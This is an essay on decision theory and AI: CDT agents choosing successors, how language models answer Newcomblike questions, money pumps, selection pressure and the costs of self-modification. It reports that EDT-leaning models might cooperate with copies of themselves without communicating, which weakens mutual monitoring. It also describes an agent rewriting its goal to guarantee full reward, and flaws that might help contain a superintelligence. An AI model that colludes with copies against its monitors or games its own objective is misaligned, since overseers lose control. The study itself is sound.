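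Another participant, Linda Linsefors, asked how the responder would know the successor's history. The successor could pretend that it had always followed something like FDT, or leave its origin in doubt. A CDT agent has ordinary causal reasons to build a successor that does this, and it would work if no records survived and nobody could guess the successor's origin. Responders might react by demanding $9.99 from every proposer with an unknown past. If the proposers who refuse would have accepted an even split, this demand earns responders more only when slightly more than half of all such proposers give in.

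Cohen's last answer is that the first very powerful AI might have no rivals. If it could stop anyone from building a challenger, it would never meet the responder. He adds that a first AI without this ability wouldn't meet his standard for a good outcome anyway. This answer requires a single system to get far ahead of all others and stay there, so it fails if several AIs have similar power or if the first one later meets an alien intelligence. Cohen admits that he would be conceding a lot if his case depended on this answer.

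### Agents outside causal contact

Another objection to Cohen's plan is that a CDT agent can miss out on gains from cooperation even if no one exploits it. Suppose the universe, or a multiverse, contains many agents that reason alike but are too far apart to ever interact. They would all be better off if each spent some of its resources on things the others value. EDT and FDT agents may cooperate here, as they would with a copy in the next room, while a CDT agent keeps everything for itself.

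Self-modification doesn't help, because a CDT agent can't influence these distant agents by rewriting itself. One of Cohen's critics believed that most of the value an AI could create lies in those distant places, and therefore that starting with CDT could cause a catastrophic loss.

Cohen replied that nothing we do makes a difference there. Choosing which program to run, like any other act, has only causal consequences. It doesn't change what any program outputs, because that is a mathematical fact. He thought even 0.1% of the resources for AI safety would be too much to spend on finding out whether we can change mathematics. The critic said Cohen would then have to defect against his own copy, and Cohen agreed. He would rather be someone who cooperates, but only in the sense that he would rather play against a cooperator than a defector.

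The critic agreed that no one can change mathematics, but would still cooperate. If the laws of physics have already fixed the future, someone deciding whether to walk off a cliff can't change it, but they should still think about what would happen if they walked off. Cohen thought the two cases were different because the world would differ depending on which act he picked, while mathematics would stay the same.

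The dispute is over whether to judge a program only by what running it would cause, so Cohen can't settle it by pointing out that the CDT agent will choose a better program. Starting with CDT loses nothing by his standard, but anyone who also counts what a choice is evidence for has a reason to care about the starting rule, even if no AI ever plays the ultimatum game. How much they should care depends on how many distant agents reason as we do and what they want, which nobody can observe.

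### Trusting an agent to choose its replacement

Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, objected more generally to relying on "Son of X", the agent X would turn itself into. He found the idea *opaque* because we can't reason about what X will do without first working out what it would become, and we probably understand that agent much less well than we understand X. He also found it *unmotivated* because our reasons for liking X may not be reasons for liking its successor. If we had good reasons to like the successor, he pointed out, we would probably have given it its own name.

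Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed that this made the successor unsatisfying to think about, but he didn't see it as a reason to avoid building X. He argued that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. He accepted that a poor decision theory would have some drawbacks in the short term, but thought other problems were much more pressing, such as getting an AI to learn from limited data what its designers intend.

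Christiano is right that we can't expect to understand every later decision in advance. But we can trust an agent in most matters and still know it has a particular weakness. You might trust a friend with your savings but not want them to negotiate with a kidnapper. If FDT's defenders are right, a CDT agent reasons well about nearly everything but makes a systematic mistake when others can simulate it. Its choice of successor would make this mistake permanent, so we have special reason not to delegate that choice.

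Garrabrant's own work suggests another way the starting rule could last. He asked how an agent could be updateless about facts it learns by calculating, such as the millionth digit of π. He proposed that a version of the agent with little computing power should choose the program the agent will run when it has more. The later program can use the results of its calculations, but the early version has already decided how it will respond to them. He noticed that this happens whenever an agent that can rewrite itself gains computing power over time. The early version needs a decision rule to make the choice, and his proposal doesn't specify which. A weak program with a poor rule could therefore set policy for a much more capable one.

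Wei Dai would prefer an AI to work out decision theory by doing good philosophy instead of applying the rule it already has. He suggested that it may be dangerous to spend superhuman amounts of computation on anything else until this is done. He worries, though, that the AI might do the philosophy badly. Yudkowsky was already sceptical in 2012 of leaving such questions to an AI, because philosophical problems are hard precisely when nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer. He compared the idea to claiming to have a program that would solve the problem of free will if given a thousand years of processor time.

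Cohen's CDT agent looks for the successor with the best effects. It would ask whether effects are the right criterion only if asking would itself have good effects, so even a brilliant CDT agent might never raise the philosophical question that Dai wants it to answer.

### Several stable end points

Yudkowsky says that decision theory has multiple "fixpoints", or reflectively stable rules, and that an agent starting from CDT doesn't end up at FDT. He compares this to an AI that wants paperclips, which gets better at making them as it becomes more intelligent but doesn't start to want something else. If decision rules persist in the way goals do, designers can't count on self-improvement to produce the rule they wanted.

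One participant in a later discussion expected much more agreement. He compared decision rules to the probabilities people start with before they see any evidence. Those probabilities differ, but people who see enough of the same evidence usually end up with similar beliefs, unless one of them gave the truth a probability of zero. He guessed that all the minds anyone actually builds might end up with similar rules, though he said nobody had studied this and he wasn't confident.

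The successors of CDT and EDT agents converge to some extent, since both cooperate with copies made after the rewrite. But a CDT agent ignores connections that aren't causal, and evidence can't change this, much as it can't raise a probability of zero. Showing the agent that one-boxers usually get rich won't change its decision, because it already accepts the statistics and treats them as irrelevant.

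Another participant suggested building AIs that avoid acting on decision theories humans might reject after reflection, and that help humans work out which ones they do endorse. He called such AIs "decision-theoretically corrigible". Designers might then be able to postpone the choice of decision theory, provided that the AI didn't face a Newcomblike problem before the humans had finished.

### How language models answer Newcomblike questions

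All of this assumes that somebody builds an AI that starts with CDT. A language model learns from human writing and later training, and nobody writes a decision rule into it. What it learns may not amount to any single rule, but researchers can still test which answers it tends to choose.

The main test is DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes 407 of them as capability questions with objectively correct answers, on which random guessing scores 40%. A typical one asks what CDT would recommend in a given situation. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic,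 gets 98% of the capability questions right, so if it rejects CDT, it does so knowing what CDT recommends.

Anthropic gave the same questions to several of its recent models, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The models that understood the theories better also agreed with EDT more often, as an earlier study had found. Both scores increased when the models used more computation to answer. The benchmark's team found a correlation of about 0.8 between understanding and rejecting CDT across all the developers it compared. The correlation was 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only 0.55 among OpenAI's, and the team doesn't know why.

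A high EDT score doesn't show that a model favours EDT over FDT. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of another Anthropic model, members of the benchmark team say the two theories almost always give the same answer to these questions. Of the answers they examined where Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, 13 were on questions where EDT and FDT recommend the same thing, so the model departed from both. Another 16 were on questions that also test something else. One of these questions asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, although someone who rejects CDT might say the same.

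Other tests also find that models reject CDT. The University of Latvia thesis *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās* tested 15 models on 64 Newcomblike problems and collected 5,760 responses. Support for EDT averaged 84%. In an informal test from June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, every model took one box. None explicitly cited FDT, and the author warns that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons.

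*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a follow-up with models from early 2026, added the smoking lesion problem, and the models chose to smoke. One-boxing and smoking both fit FDT, but many defenders of EDT think it also recommends smoking in realistic versions of the problem. The wording of the prompt can also affect the answer. In another informal test, Fable 5 took two boxes by default, but one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

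Training could still push models towards CDT. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning might do this because many of its algorithms favour actions that cause a model to get high reward. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment on this in which Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, faced 32 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

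For each version, the model produced 16 answers at a time, and the experimenters scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. They reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. If 8 answers cooperate and 8 defect, each cooperator scores about −0.07, each defector scores about 1.07, and the average is 0.5. So training encourages defection, even though every answer would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected.

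After 70 rounds of this training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. These questions weren't part of the training, so the effect extended beyond the game. One reader who generally prefers FDT thought FDT would probably recommend defection in this setting too. If so, the evidence of a move towards CDT is the model's changed answers to abstract questions, because defection alone would fit either theory.

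The experimenters designed the training to produce the effect cheaply, and they think it very unlikely that companies will train their models on games this close to the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. They expect ordinary training with several agents to push models towards CDT more weakly and less consistently, and think companies may be able to counteract this. They also asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, and each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. These two models don't seem to start from CDT, though their answers don't show what they would do when something is at stake.

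A model's leaning towards a decision rule could have effects long before the model can choose a successor. Anthropic points out that models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with copies of themselves without communicating. This could make it risky to use such models to monitor one another, though it could also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with them. If companies run many copies of a model for years before any of them can rewrite itself, Cohen can't assume the time before the handover is short enough to ignore.

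## Whether competition removes agents that cannot commit

A decision rule that loses money could disappear even if no agent ever rewrites itself. Agents that follow the rule would gradually lose resources to others, who could use those resources to grow or copy themselves. Something like this happens when drivers leave unreliable hitchhikers in the desert. Competition can remove agents this way only if they lose something by failing to keep to their plans that ordinary foresight couldn't have saved.

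### Money pumps

A *money pump* is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one, although together they are certain to leave it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each improvement. After three trades it has its apple back and is three pence poorer. Similarly, a *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent accepts individually but that together lose it money however events turn out. Some Dutch books, in which the bookmaker offers the bets at different times, can exploit a dynamically inconsistent agent.

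The agent described earlier that halves the value of everything beyond today (β = 0.5, δ = 1) is easy to pump if it is naive. Suppose it holds a claim to 10 units on day 10. On day 0 it pays 1 unit to exchange this for a claim to 15 units on day 11, which it values 2.5 units more highly. On day 10 it pays another unit to change back, because the 10 units are now immediate. It then holds its original claim but has lost 2 units.

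A sophisticated agent with the same discount function avoids this pump. On day 0 it foresees that it would later trade back, so it declines the first trade. But if the trader makes the second offer without warning, the sophisticated agent pays both times too.

Foresight also makes a different money pump possible. Suppose the agent owns a claim to 15 units on day 11, and a trader announces that she will offer 10 units for it on day 10. On day 0, the agent knows it will accept and regards this as a loss of 2.5 units, so it will pay her up to that amount not to make the offer. An agent that could trust itself to decline would keep the claim without paying her.

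### An offer to a CDT buyer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a way to do this to CDT agents, even ones that don't discount the future. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer cannot choose at random.

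Any box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average and the buyer loses $0.25. EDT and FDT agents buy nothing. A CDT agent starts from probabilities that its choice can't affect. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be its probabilities that the seller expected it to take the first or the second box, and *p*<sub>0</sub> its probability that she expected it to take neither. Then

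$$P(\text{first box full}) + P(\text{second box full}) = (p_0 + p_2) + (p_0 + p_1) = 1 + p_0 \ge 1$$

At least one box therefore has a 50% or greater chance of being full, so it seems to be worth at least $1.50. The agent buys it, expecting to gain at least $0.50. After paying, the agent can infer from its own choice what the seller probably predicted, and it agrees with her that the box is worth $0.75.

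The seller can profit with much lower accuracy. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT agent still values at least one box at $1.05 or more, but the box it buys is worth about $0.95 on average. Predicting people this well is plausible. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against humans and had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it had lost.

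In the second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A CDT agent can't commit on Monday to declining the boxes, and it knows it will buy one on Tuesday. It treats its future choice like any other uncertain event, so it expects to lose $0.25 and pays the $0.20. It loses the $0.20 for certain, although it could have turned down both offers and lost nothing.

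An EDT agent that knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so the loss comes from the rule the agent will use on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this inconsistency is harder to excuse than the one in Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent changes its mind because the predictor has made her prediction in the meantime. Here, the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday.

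A CDT agent could do better by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. If one box is full and the agent picks at random, it gains $0.50 on average. However, CDT never makes the agent strictly prefer tossing the coin, and if one box always holds an extra cent, the agent may have a reason not to. The seller could also empty both boxes whenever she sees the agent toss a coin.

Another defence is for the agent to follow on Tuesday the plan it would have chosen on Monday. This avoids the $0.20 loss, but the agent still loses $0.25 on average if it first meets the seller on Tuesday, when it has no earlier plan to follow. A third defence is to consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. The agent then buys nothing, because each box is probably empty under at least one set. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so an agent can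 avoid losing money to this seller without becoming a one-boxer.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a repeated version in which the agent loses $1 every round and keeps playing. This happens only if the agent decides whether to play and which box to take in a single step. If it first had to decide whether to enter, a CDT agent with foresight would stay out, for the same reason that it pays on Monday. An agent that can rewrite itself could also stop losing after the first round, because the seller hasn't yet made her next prediction. Rewriting itself wouldn't help if the seller worked from an old copy of its code, as in retro blackmail.

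### Ahmed's sequential argument

Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* uses a sequence of choices to attack the reasoning behind two-boxing. Two-boxers say you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some particular alternative would have left you better off. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this rule should also apply it to sequences of acts, and that CDT agents can choose sequences that break it.

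In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2021) sets out the example, which Ahmed calls Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if a nearly infallible predictor expected you to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing the contents, you must bet on whether she predicted your choice correctly. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

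| Choice and bet | She predicted one box | She predicted two | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 | $125 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 | −$25 |

A CDT agent will bet that the predictor was right, because she nearly always is. It knows this when it chooses its boxes, so it may take one box or two, depending on what it thinks she predicted. Either way, it knows that making the other choice of boxes and betting that she was wrong would have paid $50 more, whatever she predicted.

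Schwarz accepts that CDT breaks the rule for sequences, but thinks the rule is wrong. At each stage the agent controls only its present choice, so it should treat its later choice like somebody else's. Two players who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would each have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, an agent choosing its boxes can't also make itself place a bet it will later think is foolish. Schwarz favours a form of CDT that picks the best of the self-consistent options, which here means taking one box and betting that the predictor was right.

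The last column shows why this case is weak evidence that competition removes CDT agents. Schwarz's version of CDT breaks Ahmed's rule and still gets $125, the highest of the usual results. The "better" sequence usually loses $25, because the predictor would have foreseen that choice too. An agent that settles on two boxes gets only $25, but it loses nothing to an opponent.

Casper presents another of Ahmed's insurance cases, in which a CDT agent does lose for certain. A lesion makes smoking harmful, and more than 75% of smokers have it, while more than 75% of non-smokers don't. Smoking is worth 1 without the lesion and −1 with it. After choosing whether to smoke, an agent that smoked can bet that it has the lesion, and an agent that didn't smoke can bet that it doesn't have it. The agent wins 0.5 if the bet is correct and loses 1.5 if it is wrong.

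Suppose a CDT agent with foresight thinks there is a 60% chance that it has the lesion. It knows that it will accept the bet either way, since by then its choice about smoking will be evidence in the bet's favour. If it smokes, it will end up with −0.5. If it doesn't smoke, it expects −0.7, because it still thinks it probably has the lesion. So it smokes, accepts the bet and loses 0.5 for certain, when it would have lost nothing by doing neither.

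This case doesn't require anyone to predict the agent, but offering the bet isn't profitable. If 80% of smokers have the lesion, the bookmaker loses 0.1 on average each time a smoker accepts. The bookmaker in Newcomb Insurance also nearly always pays out. Competitors therefore have little reason to create these situations, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller has a strong reason to look for CDT buyers.

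### A simulation of FDT and CDT agents

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) tested the selection argument with a computer simulation. Each generation, agents earned points by playing a game. The program then copied 1% of the agents and removed 1%, with high earners more likely to be copied and low earners more likely to be removed. It also gave 0.1% of the agents a new type at random. FDT and CDT agents were the main competitors. Topper left EDT out because of its "problems and unpopularity", so the results don't show how EDT agents would do.

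The first game was a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 7 points if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 10 and the other got 1. The population of 10,000 contained equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, with the defectors representing CDT agents. Before each game, every player received a signal that identified its opponent's type correctly 90% of the time. FDT agents worked out that they should cooperate only when the signal said their opponent was another FDT agent. In the first generation, their expected score was 6.8 points a game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they went on to take over the population.

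When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. They began to win when it was right about 65% of the time. When Topper started with far more CDT agents than FDT agents, the FDT agents still won, but only if agents sometimes changed type at random. Without these changes, the ratio stayed at around nine to one. FDT agents started cooperating with each other only when the two groups were about equal in size, so the random changes, rather than higher earnings, seem to have brought their numbers up to that level.

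In the second game, each agent faced two transparent boxes, one that might hold 10,000 and one that always held 1,000. When the predictor was right 99% of the time, an FDT agent could expect 9,910 and a CDT agent 1,100. FDT agents took over within 200 generations even when the population began with none. Topper then ran six trials with random prizes and accuracies above 50%. FDT agents quickly took over in three of them, and the lowest accuracy in those three was 68.9%.

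The third game did not involve commitment. Players tried to guess two thirds of the average guess, and random guessers took part alongside the FDT and CDT agents. FDT agents ended up as about 78% of the population and CDT agents as 22%. But Topper had programmed the CDT agents to ignore other CDT agents when estimating the average, which he acknowledges was a rather shallow model. A CDT agent can estimate what similar agents will guess even if it thinks it can't influence them, so the result mostly reflects that programming choice.

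The set-up also decides much of the outcome in the other two games. The signals are informative, no agent can fake one, and being readable doesn't itself lower an agent's payoff. CDT agents can't rewrite themselves, sign contracts or build up a reputation. FDT agents know that others of their type who receive the same signal will do the same thing, and the extra reasoning doesn't reduce their payoff. Because they switch to defecting or two-boxing whenever that has a higher payoff, they have many chances to do better than CDT agents in the first two games and almost none to do worse.

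Selection also acts on agents' behavior, regardless of the reasoning behind it. In the first generation of the first game, an agent with one fixed rule, to cooperate only when the signal is "FDT", would do as well as an FDT agent if others identified it as FDT. And a two-boxer can accept every result, just as two-boxers accept that one-boxers usually end up richer.

### How fast the losses add up

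An agent that loses 1% of its resources in each encounter has 90% left after 10 encounters, 37% after 100, and less than 0.01% after 1,000. Even if it earns money in the meantime, it will fall behind a rival that earns at the same rate without these losses. Fixed losses take longer to matter. An agent with $1 million that loses an average of $0.25 on each box would have to buy 40,000 boxes to lose 1% of its wealth.

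For competition to remove a decision rule in this way, several things have to be true.

- Agents that use the rule keep meeting situations in which it costs them something.
- Other parties can predict these agents well enough to treat them differently, and they gain by doing so.
- The rule is heritable, meaning that copies and successors of an agent decide in the same way.
- There is enough time for the losses to accumulate before something else replaces the agent.

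Software meets the third condition unusually well, because an exact copy of a program has the same decision rule. It may fail the fourth if developers replace a system every year for reasons unrelated to Newcomblike problems. The first AI would fail the second condition if it prevented anyone from building a rival.

A weakness can last indefinitely if the situations where it does harm are rare. Casper argues that even a superintelligent system could have a stable flaw that makes it choose badly in unusual situations but does little or no harm in ordinary ones. He thinks some flaws of this kind might help people contain such a system, which would give its designers a reason to preserve them.

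Self-modification weakens the third condition. An agent that notices its losses and rewrites itself keeps its remaining resources, so the old rule disappears but the agent survives. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that competition could change an AI's goals as well as its decision rule. An AI might alter its utility function to make its promises and threats more effective, if others could at least partly observe the change. They think AIs in highly competitive environments might end up with nearly the same utility function, whatever goals they started with.

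### Which traders survive in a market

Economists have studied a related question about financial markets: whether traders with mistaken beliefs eventually lose their wealth to better-informed ones. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) prove that in complete markets, where traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event, survival depends only on how much traders discount the future and how accurate their beliefs are, not on their attitudes to risk.

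Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006) combines the two traits in a survival index, for an economy in which the same random event repeats independently in each period:

$$s_i = \log \beta_i - \sum_s \rho(s)\,\log\frac{\rho(s)}{\rho_i(s)}$$

Here β<sub>*i*</sub> is the trader's discount factor, which is higher for more patient traders. The true probability of outcome *s* is ρ(*s*), and ρ<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) is the probability the trader gives it. The sum measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth and is zero if they are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

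For example, suppose the event is the toss of a fair coin.

| Trader | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but impatient | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.051 |
| Mistaken but patient | 0.98 | 0.6 | −0.041 |

The mistaken trader survives because its extra saving outweighs its bad bets. If these are the only two traders, market prices will eventually imply a 60% chance of heads. The accurate trader disappears, but it hasn't made a mistake by its own standards, since it preferred to spend its money early.

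Blume and Easley's traders all discount exponentially, and none of them predicts the others' choices, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that can't commit. It does show that a market can remove a perfectly consistent agent for being impatient. An agent with a strong bias towards the present would probably lose wealth to more patient traders for the same reason, even if nobody used it as a money pump. Blume and Easley also found that in incomplete markets, attitudes to risk can affect survival, and the traders with the most accurate beliefs may not win.

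### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

Some AI researchers have argued that an advanced AI will behave as though it maximises expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit it for money, and a competent system wouldn't allow this. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) thinks this claim is too strong. He expects some pressure against exploitable behaviour, because developers will work hard to make AI capable and capable systems will tend to outcompete weaker ones, but he doubts that this pressure will remove such behaviour completely.

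One reason competition might not remove agents that cannot commit is that the benefit of committing is smaller than it looks. An AI loses nothing to a money pump unless somebody knows its preferences, wants to take advantage of them, and has something suitable to trade. A determined opponent could also use methods that work against an agent with perfectly consistent preferences, such as giving it false information, as fraudsters do, or knowing more about the stock market, as investors do.

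The protection also has drawbacks. Effort spent on making an AI's preferences consistent could have gone into teaching it about finance, which might save it more money. Calculating expected utilities in full detail takes an impractical amount of computing power. And an AI with circular preferences may not want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor preferred A to C, it might pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI would regard as paying for something worse.

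Bales notes that successful institutions can be exploitable too. The members of a company's board may each have consistent preferences, but a majority can still prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies that face fierce competition keep using majority votes, presumably because the problem rarely does them much harm or because voting has other advantages. Bales concludes that competition will probably push AI towards avoiding exploitation, mainly in situations that it meets often and where others are likely to take advantage of it.

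He is writing about the axioms of expected utility theory. An agent can satisfy all of them, follow CDT and still buy a box from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller. But his comparison of costs and benefits also applies to CDT agents. A CDT agent that meets such a seller once a year has little to gain from a new decision rule, while one that trades every second with programs that have read its code could soon be ruined.

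### Contracts and reputation

Competition may also favour agents that get outside help. If the hitchhiker can sign a contract that a court will enforce, it will pay in town to avoid a larger penalty, even if it remains a CDT agent. A driver who knows this will take it there.

Reputation can have the same effect when agents meet repeatedly. In Topper's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 3 points once. If the other player then defects in every later round, the first player loses 3 points each time. A CDT agent that expects this response will cooperate if the chance of another round is at least 50%. It doesn't have to believe that its choice is evidence about its opponent's, because defecting would *cause* the later losses.

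Market rules can also protect agents from their own later choices. Suppose the law allowed Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer to return a box unopened for a full refund. A CDT agent would buy one, realise it was probably empty, and get its dollar back. Borrowing limits similarly restrict how much traders can lose by betting on mistaken beliefs. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) analyses such limits, along with transaction costs, and proposes a way to judge when they improve a market.

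These arrangements cost money, which an FDT agent saves only if the other party can tell that it will keep its word. A driver who can't tell which passengers will pay may refuse an FDT agent without a contract but accept a CDT agent with one. Where courts are cheap and agents' intentions are hard to detect, CDT agents with good contracts could do just as well as FDT agents.

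## What self-modification costs and when it is unavailable

A CDT agent that can sign a contract has less reason to rewrite itself, because the rewrite gains it only what the contract doesn't already provide. Rewriting also takes effort and can go wrong. An agent that maximises expected utility should replace itself only if

$$q\,G > C + r\,S$$

Here *q* is the chance that the agent meets the problem and has changed itself in time. *G* is what the agent gains from the change in that case, and *C* is the direct cost of making the change. *r* is the chance that the successor is faulty, and *S* is what the agent loses if the successor is faulty. The condition combines premise (3), that the gain exceeds the cost, with the deadline in premise (4).

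Suppose a CDT agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it will face Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. If it does face the problem, having bound itself beforehand would gain it $799,000 on average, so binding itself now is worth $7,990. Rewriting its decision rule costs $5,000, and a 0.1% chance that a mistake in the new program will ruin a $10 million business adds an expected cost of $10,000. The total of $15,000 is more than the rewrite is worth, so the agent keeps its old rule. If the chance of facing the problem is 2%, the rewrite is worth $15,980 and the agent goes ahead.

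A narrower change would cost less, because an instruction to take one box in this one problem is easier to check than a new decision rule. If the instruction had only a 0.01% chance of causing the disaster, its total cost would be $6,000, and the agent would accept it even if the problem had only a 1% chance of arising. But if the agent expects ten different problems, each with a 1% chance of arising and the same gain, ten separate edits would cost $60,000, while one new rule would still cost $15,000. This supports Yudkowsky's guess that an AI would make one general change rather than many small fixes.

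The agent may also do better by waiting. At 2%, rewriting now is worth only $980 more than it costs. If the agent waits until it hears that a predictor is coming, it pays the $15,000 only when it needs the change. Even if the warning comes in time only one time in ten, waiting is worth $1,568 on average. This assumes that the agent can work as carefully in a hurry. If rushing raised the chance of a faulty successor to 10%, that risk alone would cost $1 million, and the agent would not rewrite itself even after a warning.

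### Putting off the repair

A present-biased agent's bias also affects its decision about whether to fix that bias. Before day 10, an agent that halves the value of everything beyond today (β = 0.5) gains only 2.5 units, by its own valuation, from making its day-10 self wait a day for 15 units instead of taking 10. If the edit costs 3 units on the day the agent makes it, the agent will not make it.

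| Day of evaluation | Day of the repair | Cost | Gain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 0 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Day 0 | Day 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Day 1 | Day 1 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

On day 0, the agent refuses to make the repair and plans to make it on day 1. On day 1, the sacrifice is immediate, so it refuses again and plans to make the repair on day 2. This continues until day 9, when it turns down its last chance. A naive agent believes each new plan, while a sophisticated agent knows that it will never carry one out but still won't give up 3 today for something it values at 2.5.

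An agent with a stronger bias (a lower β) has more to fix but is less willing to give anything up to fix it. In this example, any agent with β below about 0.67 takes the 10 units, but only one with β above 0.6 would give up 3 units immediately to stop itself. The repair is therefore worthwhile to an agent with β = 0.65 but not to one with β = 0.3.

Making the edit less burdensome doesn't always solve the problem. If the edit meant an immediate loss of 2 units, the agent with β = 0.5 would gain 0.5 by making it today. But it would rather make the edit tomorrow, when it expects a net gain of 1.5. A naive agent therefore puts off the edit until day 9, the last possible day, and would never make it if there were no last day.

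The agent doesn't make the repair because it would have to pay immediately. If someone would edit its program today and bill it tomorrow, the 3-unit cost would seem like only 1.5, and the agent would accept. It could also use a small binding device to secure this larger one, by setting a timer today that makes the edit tomorrow. It would pay up to 1 unit to do this, but the timer must be one it can't switch off, because tomorrow it will want to cancel it.

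### Later selves that the agent ignores or cannot reach

An agent with β = 0 cares only about what happens today. It may foresee that it will take the 10 units on day 10, but it has no objection. Premise (1) fails for this agent, since there is no later choice that it now disapproves of. It wouldn't pay a penny to improve its successor, and it would accept a penny to make its successor worse. It therefore has no reason to modify itself into a more patient agent, though competition might remove it.

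An agent may also be unable to bind a later self that it does care about. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) assumes that agents can commit to future decisions unless their later selves forget the commitment or have different preferences. Its main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday without knowing what day it is. Experimenters have tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, she never wakes again. If it landed tails, they give her a potion that makes her forget Monday, and she wakes on Tuesday, again without knowing the day.

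On Sunday, Beauty can commit both of her later selves to a plan, but on Monday she can't commit her Tuesday self, who won't remember anything she decided. She may not want to, either. Armstrong points out that she wouldn't necessarily give up one chocolate on Monday so that her Tuesday self could have three. She would if the chocolates served a cause she was devoted to, or if she cared equally about all her selves. But a selfish Beauty might not care about herself after the memory loss. Her Monday and Tuesday selves would then both want "everything for me", with "me" meaning a different person for each.

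The potion blocks only commitments that rely on memory. If Beauty locked something away on Monday, it would still be locked on Tuesday. But when she wakes, she doesn't know whether using a lock would help, because it helps only if today is Monday and the coin landed tails. Philosophers disagree about how likely this is, and two standard ways of reasoning give probabilities of 1/4 and 1/3. If she cares about her Tuesday self, a lock that saves that self $100 is worth either $25 or about $33 to her, so people who agree on everything else could disagree about whether to pay $30 for it. Armstrong instead looks for the best decision without assigning either probability.

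If operators restore a program from a saved copy every night, the program is in a worse position than Beauty. Restoring the copy would erase the program's memories and also undo any changes it had made to its own code. To bind the next day's version, the program would have to alter the saved copy or use a device outside itself.

### How errors build up

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) compare three kinds of agent to examine when an agent with unlimited power to rewrite itself would do so harmlessly. At every step in their model, the agent chooses both what to do in the world and what program or goals to have at the next step.

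| Agent | Judges the future by | Assumes its later choices will come from | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goals | Its current or its future program | Gives itself goals that it can't fail to achieve |
| Ignorant | Its current goals | Its current program | May damage itself without noticing |
| Realistic | Its current goals | The program it will then be running | Makes only harmless changes |

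An AI that plays chess through a text interface might find a bug that would let it replace its goal of winning with one that gives it full marks whatever happens. A hedonistic agent would make the change, but a realistic agent wouldn't, because it can see that its future self would stop trying to win.

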